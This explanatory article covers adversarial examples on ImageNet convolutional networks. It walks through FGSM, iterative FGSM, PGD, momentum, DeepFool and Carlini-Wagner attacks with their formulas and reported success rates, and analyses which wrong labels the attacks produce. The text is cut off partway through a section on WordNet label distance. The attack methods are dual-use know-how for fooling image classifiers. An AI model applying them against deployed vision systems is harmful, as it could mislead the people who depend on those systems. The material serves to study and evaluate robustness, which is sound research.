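# Adversarial examples on ImageNet convolutional networks: why small perturbations change the label, and which wrong labels result

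## Images, classifiers and small perturbations

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that an image classifier mislabels it. The effect has been known since 2013 and is easy to reproduce, because even when a neural network labels photographs well, a short computation finds a faint pattern of pixel changes that makes it mislabel a particular photograph. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and the wrong label itself is one source of evidence. In a data set of handwritten digits, a wrong label can only be another digit, but ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for testing classifiers, has a thousand classes. A classifier may mislabel a spaniel as another kind of spaniel or as a piece of kitchen equipment, and an explanation of adversarial examples should account for both errors.

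### ImageNet and its thousand classes

The classes come from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into sets called synsets and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy, in which "whippet" sits below "dog" and "dog" below "mammal". The full ImageNet collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets by August 2014. Nearly all work on adversarial examples uses only the 1,000 classes of an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers constructed it. They chose the 1,000 synsets so that none is an ancestor of another, so the list can include "whippet" or "dog" but not both. Since 2012 the competition has had 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation images, 50 per class. Attack studies usually take their images from the validation set.

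Each image has exactly one label, even if it shows several things. If a dog holds a tennis ball and the label is the dog's breed, "tennis ball" counts as an error. So some wrong labels that look absurd in a table look less absurd next to the picture.

The classes are spread very unevenly over the hierarchy. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, count 522 classes of artifacts and 410 of organisms. Of the organisms, 130 are canines, 59 are birds and 13 are felines. Vehicles have 66 classes, fungi seven and beverages four. There are so many dogs because the organisers replaced 90 synsets with dog breeds in 2012 to test finer distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120. Only three classes are in the person branch, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists them as groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

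If an attack on a picture of a beagle picked its wrong label at random from the other 999, it would choose another canine about 13 per cent of the time (129 of the 999 labels). For a picture of a beverage, the chance of choosing another beverage would be 0.3 per cent. When studies report how often a label stays within its group, those rates need to be compared with such baselines.

Researchers usually measure how unrelated two labels are by semantic distance, which is how far apart the two classes lie in the WordNet hierarchy. This distance is based on meaning, so it may not match how similar the classes look. A lemon and a tennis ball, for example, are far apart in WordNet, but a small yellow sphere could pass for either.

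### From pixels to a label

The networks discussed here take an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. A convolutional layer slides many small filters over this grid. Each filter is a block of weights. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps. Between layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. Without it, the stacked layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The maps shrink from 112 by 112 to 7 by 7 through the network, while their number grows.

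At the end the network averages each map into one number. ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, is left with 2,048 numbers at this point. A last layer forms 1,000 different weighted sums of them, one per class. These sums are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$, and the label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which researchers treat as probabilities:

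$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Lecture slides from UC Davis give an example with three classes, whose scores, or logits, are 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001. Car leads cat by 1.9 in the logits and is nearly seven times as probable, because softmax depends exponentially on the differences between logits. It depends only on those differences, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change the probabilities.

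Training needs a number for how wrong the network is on a given image. Counting right and wrong labels will not do, since the label stays the same under most small changes of the weights and then jumps. Course notes from Duke University explain the usual way round this, which is to put the softmax score in place of the hard label and define the loss on that. The standard choice is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$. If the picture in the example shows a cat, the loss is −log 0.13, or about 2.04; a network that gave "cat" a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 0.01. A little algebra puts the same loss in terms of logits:

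$$L = -\log p_y = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}\Big)$$

The difference $z_y - z_j$ is the margin of the correct class over class $j$. The label is correct as long as every margin is positive. Classes with the smallest margins dominate the sum, and this affects which wrong label an attack produces.

These networks are also differentiable, so attacks on them take little computation. Stanford University's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describes the whole network as "a single differentiable score function" from pixels to class scores. Training uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. The same calculus gives the derivatives with respect to the 150,528 input values, so an attacker can hold the weights fixed and use these derivatives to change the picture.

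### ResNet and DenseNet

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a plain 34-layer network had a higher validation error than an 18-layer one (28.54 against 27.94 per cent). Its training error was also higher, so overfitting was not the cause. They addressed this in ResNet by adding skip connections. A block of layers computes a function $F(x)$ of its input $x$, and the skip connection adds the input back, so the output is $F(x) + x$. If a block has nothing useful to add, training can push $F$ towards zero so that the block passes its input on. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03 per cent, below that of the 18-layer network. Because each block adds to a running sum, a feature computed by an early block reaches later blocks mixed with whatever the blocks in between have added.

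DenseNet, introduced by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016) in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, keeps the short paths between layers but concatenates feature maps instead of adding them. Each layer receives the unchanged maps of all earlier layers in its block and appends a few of its own, 32 in the ImageNet versions. DenseNet-121, the version that attack studies use most, has four blocks of 6, 12, 24 and 16 layers. Between blocks, a transition layer halves the number of maps and their width and height. The last block ends with 1,024 maps, half as many as ResNet-50 has. ResNet and DenseNet learn from the same photographs and labels but combine features differently, so comparing them helps test whether a wrong label depends on the data or on the network.

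### What counts as a small change

Write the original image as $x$ and the perturbation, the list of changes to its 150,528 values, as $\delta$. The altered image $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if the network labels $x$ correctly, labels $x + \delta$ wrongly, and $\delta$ is small. "Small" requires a measure, and two are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

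The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, which grows with every value that changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm an attack may use. For the ℓ∞ norm, researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255, because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

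If ε = 8/255 and a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attack may move red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. Each value can change by about 3 per cent of the full range in either direction, which barely alters the shade. But the attack may change every pixel, and it can choose the direction separately for each of the image's 150,528 colour values. If it changes them all by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation (on a scale where values run from 0 to 1) is 8/255 times the square root of 150,528, or about 12.2. Switching 148 colour values from fully off to fully on would give about the same ℓ2 norm, but it would raise the ℓ∞ norm to 1, the largest possible, and leave scattered specks that anyone could see.

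So neither norm measures what people notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly. This hardly matters when the perturbation is very small. They could make Inception v3, another ImageNet network, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one step in 255, which is too small to see. It matters more when the perturbation is larger. Ozbulak and colleagues allow changes of up to 38/255, or 15 per cent of the range, because they want many examples that also fool other networks, and changes that large may be visible.

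### Targets, access and transfer

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one that the attacker has chosen in advance. The attacker may choose that label at random or choose one that is deliberately hard to reach. The least-likely-class attack, for example, aims for the class that the network ranks last on the unaltered image. Carlini and Wagner point out that one could carry out an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack on each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. The label from an untargeted attack is therefore the one that needs the smallest change, or nearly the smallest, so it gives some information about how the network arranges its classes around the image. The label from a targeted attack doesn't give this information because the attacker picked it, but the size of the change needed to reach it is informative.

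Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one by an attacker with minimal or no knowledge, who may only be able to submit images and see the answers. Most of the attacks that follow are white-box, because they need the architecture and the weights to compute the derivatives directly.

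An attacker without that access can sometimes make an adversarial example on one network and use it on another. The example transfers if the second network also misclassifies it. For examples made to produce a chosen target label, Ozbulak and colleagues distinguish targeted transfer, where the second network also gives the target label, from untargeted transfer, where it gives a label that is neither the target nor the correct one. Untargeted transfer is far more common on ImageNet, and a study that counts only whether the second network erred can't distinguish the two.

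### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In their targeted attack, they took an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, and looked for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that made the network output $l$ while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. Solving this exactly is very hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for the label $l$. Too much weight on size makes the perturbation too faint to change the label, and too little makes it larger than necessary, so they repeated the optimisation with different weights to find the smallest perturbation that still succeeded. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses derivatives, but it was slow. The next section covers the faster methods that replaced it.

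*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) describes altering a set of correctly classified photographs so that AlexNet, the convolutional network that had won the ImageNet competition the year before, labelled every one "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065. If this is the root-mean-square change per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, it is less than two steps out of 255. Many of the paper's adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different architecture and networks trained on a different part of the data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) adds that shallow classifiers with no hidden layers have the same weakness, so depth alone cannot be the cause.

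Szegedy and colleagues chose the label "ostrich", which is why it has so little to do with the photographs. But the network still ranked "ostrich" above 999 other classes, including the correct one, after a change too small to see. In an untargeted attack, nobody chooses the wrong label. A beagle is then often classified as another hound, which a person might also mistake it for. Sometimes, though, it is classified as an object with no visible connection to the picture, even though the picture looks the same as before.

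## How gradient attacks find a perturbation

The attacks that replaced L-BFGS need far less computation. They start from the gradient of the loss, written $\nabla L$, which lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each colour value. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss rises when that colour value rises and the others stay fixed. An attacker computes all the derivatives at once by running the image forward through the network and then applying the chain rule backwards, layer by layer, from the loss to the input.

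### FGSM: one step

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \, \delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla L(x)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats this approximation as exact and makes the sum as large as the budget allows. Each term involves only one colour value, and no value may change by more than ε. The best choice is therefore to move every value by the full ε, up where the derivative is positive and down where it is negative:

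$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x, y)\big)$$

Suppose three colour values have derivatives 0.5, −0.02 and 0.001. FGSM raises the first and third by ε and lowers the second by ε, and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.521ε. Changing the third value adds almost nothing to that rise, but it doesn't increase the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest change. Under an ℓ2 limit, every change counts towards the total, and the best step is proportional to the gradient.

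Random noise raises the loss much less than an FGSM perturbation of the same size. FGSM changes each of the image's 150,528 values in the direction that increases the loss, so the effects add up. With random noise, about half of the changes increase the loss and half decrease it, so on average they cancel.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced FGSM and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, which a later section examines. It also contains the best-known picture in the field, a photograph that a network trained on ImageNet labels "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After one FGSM step with ε = 0.007, the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, that change is less than two steps out of 255. The attack was untargeted, so nobody chose "gibbon" in advance. Gibbons are mammals like pandas, but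 they are apes rather than bears.

In this example, the network was much more confident in the wrong label than in the right one, so an adversarial example need not be a borderline case. The network classifies the perturbation by itself as "nematode", with only 8.2 per cent confidence, which means the new label is not simply the label of the added pattern.

### Which classes the untargeted gradient favours

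FGSM's formula contains only the correct class $y$, yet the gradient also depends on the wrong classes. To see how, split the cross-entropy loss into two terms:

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to a logit $z_k$ is the softmax probability $p_k$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla L = -\nabla z_y + \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

The probabilities add up to one, so $\nabla z_y$ equals $\sum_k p_k \nabla z_y$, and the two terms combine:

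$$\nabla L = \sum_k p_k \,\nabla (z_k - z_y)$$

The term for $k = y$ is zero. Every other term is the direction in pixel space that most quickly raises the score of a wrong class $k$ relative to the correct class, multiplied by the probability the network currently gives to $k$.

Take a photograph of a cat to which the network gives the probabilities 0.90 for "tabby", 0.099 for "tiger cat" and 0.001 for "toaster", ignoring the other classes. The gradient is

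$$\nabla L = 0.099\,\nabla(z_{\text{tiger cat}} - z_{\text{tabby}}) + 0.001\,\nabla(z_{\text{toaster}} - z_{\text{tabby}})$$

In the sum, tiger cat's derivative has 99 times the weight of toaster's. FGSM keeps only the sign of the sum at each colour value, so toaster's derivative can determine the direction of a change only where it has the opposite sign to tiger cat's and is more than 99 times as large in magnitude.

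If the attack takes several steps, an early imbalance between the wrong classes' weights tends to grow. Suppose a small step raises tiger cat's logit by 2 and leaves the other two unchanged. The probabilities become roughly 0.55, 0.45 and 0.0006, and tiger cat's weight is now more than 700 times toaster's.

This doesn't guarantee that the runner-up class becomes the new label. The gradients of the margins differ in length, so a class with a small weight may still contribute if a slight change to the pixels changes its logit a lot. With a thousand classes, the contributions of many improbable ones can also add up where their gradients point the same way. The weights depend on the network's ranking, not on WordNet, so "tennis ball" may well be the runner-up for the dog holding a tennis ball.

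### Changing the sign to reach a chosen class

To turn the attack into a targeted one, the attacker puts the target class $t$ in place of the correct class and reverses the sign. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the one-step version:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x, t)\big)$$

If $t$ were the correct label, the network's loss would be $L(x, t) = -\log p_t$. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for the target label, hence the minus sign. Lowering that loss is the same as raising the target's probability.

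The previous derivation, with $t$ in place of $y$ and the sign reversed, gives the direction in which the attack moves the image:

$$-\nabla L(x, t) = \sum_k p_k \,\nabla (z_t - z_k)$$

Here every term raises the target's logit. The probabilities now weight the classes that the target has to overtake, so the largest weight goes to whichever class is in the lead. For the cat photograph with "toaster" as the target, the direction is

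$$0.90\,\nabla(z_{\text{toaster}} - z_{\text{tabby}}) + 0.099\,\nabla(z_{\text{toaster}} - z_{\text{tiger cat}})$$

The weights add up to $1 - p_t$, or 0.999. If toaster's probability were one in a million, they would add up to 0.999999. With "tiger cat" as the target, they add up to 0.901. A less probable target therefore makes the gradient slightly stronger. Tabby's logit is about 2.2 above tiger cat's and about 6.8 above toaster's, so the attack has a larger gap to close when the target is toaster, but it has a clear direction from the first step.

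The untargeted weights add up to only $1 - p_y$, which is 0.1 for the cat and far less for a picture the network classifies with near certainty. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't affect FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign. But *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) explains that when the gradient is too small for the number format, the computer stores it as zero. Its sign is then also zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. The paper's remedy is a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which doesn't change when all the logits grow by the same factor.

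In a targeted attack, the gradient shrinks at the end instead. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) divides the process into three phases. While the network is confident in another class, the gradient is close to a simple comparison of that class with the target. When no class has a high probability, the gradient is a weighted sum over many classes. Once the network is confident in the target, the gradient approaches zero. In a test of 1,000 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50, the target's average probability was above 0.9 after 100 iterations.

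### Iterative FGSM, PGD and the least-likely-class attack

The gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it. Iterative FGSM therefore moves a short distance, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced it under the name basic iterative method:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{ x_n + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x_n, y)\big) \Big\}$$

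The step size α is smaller than ε. If a colour value has moved more than ε from the original, the clipping function moves it back until the difference is ε. The function also keeps every value between 0 and 255.

The iterative attack changed each value by one unit out of 255 per step and ran for the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, where ε is the budget. A budget of 8 gives ten steps. A red value that starts at 120 and rises at every step reaches 128 after eight steps and stays there for the last two. If its derivative changes sign partway through, the value turns back and may finish anywhere between 112 and 128. FGSM, by contrast, moves every value by the full budget unless it reaches 0 or 255 first.

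Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update from a different starting point. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, writes it out as

$$x_0 = x + \delta_0, \quad \delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon), \qquad x_{n+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big( x_n + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x_n, y)\big) \Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the image to the nearest point within the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, it clips each component of the perturbation to between −ε and ε, and for the ℓ2 norm, it scales the whole perturbation down until its length is within ε. Starting from a random point avoids relying on the gradient at the original image, which may be uninformative, and lets the attacker try again from a different point. Durgule evaluates each image from three random starts, taking 20 steps of size ε/4 from each, and keeps the most damaging result. On networks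 without a defence, a single start is nearly always enough.

The least-likely-class attack is iterative FGSM with a chosen target and a minus sign. Kurakin and colleagues devised it because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produced errors they found uninteresting, such as one breed of sled dog in place of another. They wanted errors like an aeroplane in place of a dog. So they took the last-ranked class as the target:

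$$t = \arg\min_k \, p_k(x), \qquad x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{ x_n - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x_n, t)\big) \Big\}$$

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) checked that the least likely class, chosen as an attack target, is unrelated to the picture. They used GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet network, to find this class for 1,000 correctly classified photographs. For 96.6 per cent of them, the shortest path in WordNet between the target and the correct class was longer than five links.

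### Why one large step misses a chosen target

One-step and iterative attacks differ most when the attacker chooses a target label. Su and colleagues attacked 18 ImageNet networks, including a 50-layer ResNet and DenseNet-121, with randomly chosen targets. One-step FGSM produced the target label for fewer than 3 per cent of images on every network and at every perturbation budget, and larger budgets lowered its success rate. With ten iterations, the success rate was high on all 18 networks.

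Targeted FGSM attacks fail more often than untargeted ones partly because a single step explores so little of the space. Once the attacker has computed the gradient, every image that FGSM could produce lies on one line from the original, and the budget sets the distance along it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives the resulting image any of the 999 wrong labels, but a targeted attack requires one particular label, which may not occur anywhere on the line.

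In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) varied a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, one the gradient direction of VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) and the other random. Across the resulting plane of images, ResNet-50 gave nine labels and none of the five networks tested gave more than 21, so each network left out at least 979 of the 1,000 classes. The exact counts mean little because they come from one plane through one photograph, but a line within the plane can't contain more labels than the plane does.

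In one test on 100 photographs, the target labels were picked by hand to be far in meaning from the correct ones. One-step attacks mostly failed to produce the target label at any size of perturbation. An iterative optimiser produced it for every photograph on all five networks, but changed colour values by a root mean square of about 23 out of 255, well above the usual limits on perturbation size. Gaussian noise never produced the target label.

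The other reason is curvature. The layers of these networks are linear apart from the functions that set negative values to zero, so the network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. A large step switches many units, so the gradient at the end of the step can differ greatly from the gradient at the start. The attack may then have followed a direction that stopped being useful long before the step ended.

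Some experiments with defences support this. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that in an ordinary network the loss curves sharply in some directions, and 20 steps of PGD are far more effective than FGSM. Adversarial training flattens the loss and narrows the gap between the two attacks. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) reports the same pattern for its own training method, with one-step attacks doing nearly as well as multi-step ones where the loss was closer to linear. Both results concern untargeted attacks, for which one step is often enough anyway. Curvature should hinder targeted attacks more, because only one wrong label counts as success.

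Small steps help because the attack can correct its direction after each one. Suppose the attacker wants "toaster" for the cat photograph, and after three steps the network gives "paper towel" a probability of 0.8. A one-step attack that reached this point would stop with the label "paper towel". In an iterative attack, the next gradient contains the term $0.8\,\nabla(z_{\text{toaster}} - z_{\text{paper towel}})$, so the next step mostly lowers "paper towel" relative to "toaster". At each step, the non-target class with the highest probability gets the largest weight in the gradient.

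Kurakin and colleagues measured how the perturbation budget affects the accuracy of Inception v3, which classified 78 per cent of unaltered validation images correctly. The table gives the percentage it still classified correctly under attack.

| Attack on Inception v3 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
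| Iterative FGSM, untargeted | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Raising ε above 4/255 doesn't make the single-step attack more effective, and at 16/255 the attack is slightly less effective. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, also found that accuracy under FGSM doesn't fall steadily as ε grows, and takes this as a sign of curvature near the original image. The iterative attack towards the least likely class does become more effective with a larger ε, and by 16/255 almost no image keeps its correct label.

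In these numbers, any wrong label counts as a success, even if it isn't the target. That is why the one-step attack looks much better here than in Su and colleagues' test. At 8/255 it made the network misclassify roughly two thirds of the images it had classified correctly, but a step towards a remote class usually produces a third class instead of the target.

In the middle row, iterative FGSM leaves a quarter of the images correctly classified however large the budget, although other studies report success rates near 100 per cent for it on the same architecture. This may be because the untargeted gradient rounded to zero on images that the network classified with near certainty. That explanation would also fit the bottom row, since the targeted gradient is strongest on those images.

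Targeted attacks take significantly more iterations to converge than untargeted ones, according to a finding by Zhao, Liu and Larson cited in *Everywhere Attack* (2025). Ozbulak and colleagues counted how many iterations targeted attacks on ResNet-50 needed before the target label first appeared. When every step changed the image by the same total amount, attacks using the plain cross-entropy gradient needed 55 iterations on average, and those using only its sign needed 116. Taking the sign discards information about which colour values matter most. It seems fast in ordinary use because it makes each step larger. With the same multiplier for both, the sign needed 80 iterations and the plain gradient 114.

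### Momentum, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner loss

Momentum changes how an iterative attack uses its gradients. *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes the momentum iterative method as one that accumulates a velocity from successive gradients. At each step the attack multiplies its running total by a decay factor μ, adds the new gradient scaled to a standard length, and moves each colour value by the sign of the total:

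$$v_{n+1} = \mu\, v_n + \frac{\nabla L(x_n, y)}{\|\nabla L(x_n, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{ x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(v_{n+1}) \big\}$$

With momentum, gradient directions that recur from step to step build up, and those that keep reversing cancel out. This mainly helps the perturbation transfer to other networks, and there is little left to gain on the network under attack. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020), iterative FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 100.0 per cent of images both with and without momentum.

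DeepFool looks for the nearest boundary between classes instead of following the loss. At the current image it treats every logit as linear and estimates the ℓ2 distance to the boundary with each wrong class $k$:

$$d_k = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla (z_y - z_k)\|_2}$$

DeepFool then moves the image to the closest of these estimated boundaries and repeats until the label changes, usually overshooting slightly so that the image crosses the boundary. This criterion disfavors improbable classes less than cross-entropy does. In the cat photograph, toaster's margin is about three times tiger cat's, so DeepFool would head for "toaster" if toaster's margin changed a little more than three times as fast with the pixels. Under cross-entropy, toaster's margin would have to change 99 times as fast to contribute as much as tiger cat's. In practice, implementations consider only a few of the highest-ranked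 classes, often ten, which rules out most remote labels.

The Carlini-Wagner loss works on logits directly. In the targeted form that Su and colleagues use, the attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda \max\Big\{ \max_{k \neq t} z_k - z_t,\; -\kappa \Big\}$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second compares the target's logit only with the highest other logit, and it stops decreasing once the target leads by κ. A search over λ sets the balance. Because the loss uses logits rather than probabilities, its gradient doesn't fade as the network becomes more confident, so an attacker who wants a very confident wrong label can set a large κ. In an untargeted version, the only wrong class that affects the gradient is the one currently ranked highest. With κ = 0, Su and colleagues' targeted attacks succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time on almost all of the 18 networks. With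 κ = 40, success on one MobileNet, a small network for phones, dropped almost to zero, even though it was among the easiest to fool with a small perturbation. The range of logits differs between networks, so a lead that is modest on one can be unreachable on another.

### Success rates on ResNet and DenseNet

Jung, Akhtar and Hassan (2021), in *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, ran 16 untargeted attacks on four networks, using 1,000 validation images that all four classified correctly. On ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, one-step FGSM changed the label of 92.4 per cent of the images, and 50-step PGD changed the label of 99.9 per cent.

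No single study gives matching figures for DenseNet-121, but several report closely related results. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models* (2023) tested FGSM on the larger DenseNet-161 with ε = 0.02, and *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) ran a momentum attack on DenseNet-201. For targeted attacks, *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) reports a result on DenseNet-121 itself, using the Po-TRIP attack with ten target classes. *PGD-Imp* (2024) attacked ResNet-50 with a PGD variant designed to make the perturbation hard to see, using a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps.

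| Network | Attack | Aim | Success (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | FGSM, one step | untargeted | 92.4 | Jung and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | iterative FGSM, 10 steps | untargeted | 99.8 | Jung and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | PGD, 50 steps | untargeted | 99.9 | Jung and colleagues |
| DenseNet-161 | FGSM, one step | untargeted | 90.1 | *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models* |
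| DenseNet-201 | momentum, multi-step | untargeted | 99.9 | *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* |
| ResNet-50 | PGD variant, 100 steps | targeted | 100.0 | *PGD-Imp* |
| DenseNet-121 | Po-TRIP | targeted | 99.0 | *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* |

The studies used different budgets and images, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. The DenseNet-161 figure is an error rate, so it may include images that the network would have misclassified without the attack. In the same test, the correct class was still in the top five for about half the images, so a single step often lowers its rank by only a few places.

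The success of a one-step attack depends heavily on the network. Jung and colleagues' FGSM attack worked on 98.3 per cent of images for MobileNet but only 66.3 per cent for Inception v3, whereas PGD reached 99.9 per cent on both. An FGSM failure is therefore weak evidence that a network resists perturbations of that size. Iterative attacks can also succeed with smaller perturbations. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports 92 per cent success for FGSM on a 50-layer ResNet, with an average ℓ2 distortion of 8.20, while PGD with an ℓ2 budget succeeded on every image with an average distortion of 3.63.

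Attacks are harder when the attacker chooses the target class, mostly for the simpler methods. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that iterative FGSM succeeds 99.1 per cent of the time without a target and 85.4 per cent with one. For the momentum attack, the rates are 100 and 99.3 per cent. Su and colleagues came close to 100 per cent even when the target was the least likely class, using both iterative FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They adjusted the perturbation budget for each network instead of fixing it at 8/255, so their result shows that gradient attacks can find a perturbation towards the least likely class, but not that it always fits within a given budget.

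## Which wrong labels the attacks produce

In counts over thousands of images, an untargeted attack usually changes the label to a class that the network had already ranked near the top. This is expected, with occasional exceptions, because the untargeted gradient favours wrong classes that already have a high probability. The examples that papers print make the exceptions look common, such as a mixing bowl labelled as a viaduct or a whole set of photographs labelled as ostriches.

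### How high the new label ranked before the attack

Jung and colleagues kept the labels from their 16 untargeted attacks on four networks, 64,000 attacked images in all. For each image, they looked up where the network had ranked the new label when it classified the unaltered photograph.

| Rank of the new label on the unaltered image | Share of the 64,000 images (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 (the runner-up class) | 52.2 |
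| 3 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 3.4 |
| 6 to 1,000 | 21.6 |
| No change of label (the attack failed) | 4.7 |

An attack that picked at random among the 999 wrong labels would hit the runner-up about once in a thousand tries. Ranks 3 to 5 account for 21.4 per cent of all attacks, including those that failed. Among successful attacks, the runner-up accounts for 55 per cent of the new labels, and ranks 2 to 5 together account for 77 per cent.

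One photograph in the test shows a pair of jeans. Before the attack, the second most probable label was "miniskirt", at 1.02 per cent. After a PGD attack, the probability of "miniskirt" was 99.34 per cent. Of the 64 attacks on this photograph, 63 produced "miniskirt" and the other produced "hoopskirt". A class can therefore be the likely result of an attack even when its initial probability is very small, as long as the other wrong classes are less probable.

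The jeans are an extreme case. For most photographs, no single label dominated across all 64 combinations of attack and network. But when Jung and colleagues looked at one network at a time, many photographs received the same wrong label from 15 or all 16 of the attacks. When they held the attack fixed and compared the four networks, the labels mostly differed. They conclude that the network influences the wrong label more than the attack does. That is probably right for attacks of this kind, but the choice of attacks somewhat favours the conclusion, because all 16 follow gradients and several are the same algorithm under a different norm. On ResNet-50, for instance, the two versions of iterative FGSM that limit the ℓ1 norm (the sum of all the changes) and the ℓ2 norm gave the same label for 947 of the 1,000 photographs.

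*Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) also reports, in a section titled "Untargeted Adversaries are Targeted", that attacked pictures of cats are mostly labelled as dogs. The cat and dog pictures lie close together in the network's second-to-last layer. The range of wrong labels seems to be narrow even in networks trained to resist attacks. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 such networks and found that untargeted attacks led to only a limited number of classes.

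### Measuring the distance between two labels

Two classes may have nothing in common even if a network ranks one highly for an image of the other. "Miniskirt" is a plausible alternative to "jeans", but a network may also rank a class highly for reasons no person would guess. Researchers therefore compare the old and new labels in WordNet to judge whether the classes are related.

The simplest method is to divide the classes into groups, such as birds or vehicles, and count how often the new label stays in the same group as the old one. The result is easy to interpret, but it depends on how the classes are grouped. The method also counts all changes to a different group equally, so if foxes and trucks are both outside the wolf's group, changing "wolf" to "fox" counts the same as changing it to "truck".

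Graded measures start from the lowest common ancestor of the two classes, which is the most specific WordNet entry above both. The Wu-Palmer similarity of classes $a$ and $b$ with lowest common ancestor $c$ is

$$\mathrm{Wup}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{depth}(c)}{\mathrm{depth}(a) + \mathrm{depth}(b)}$$

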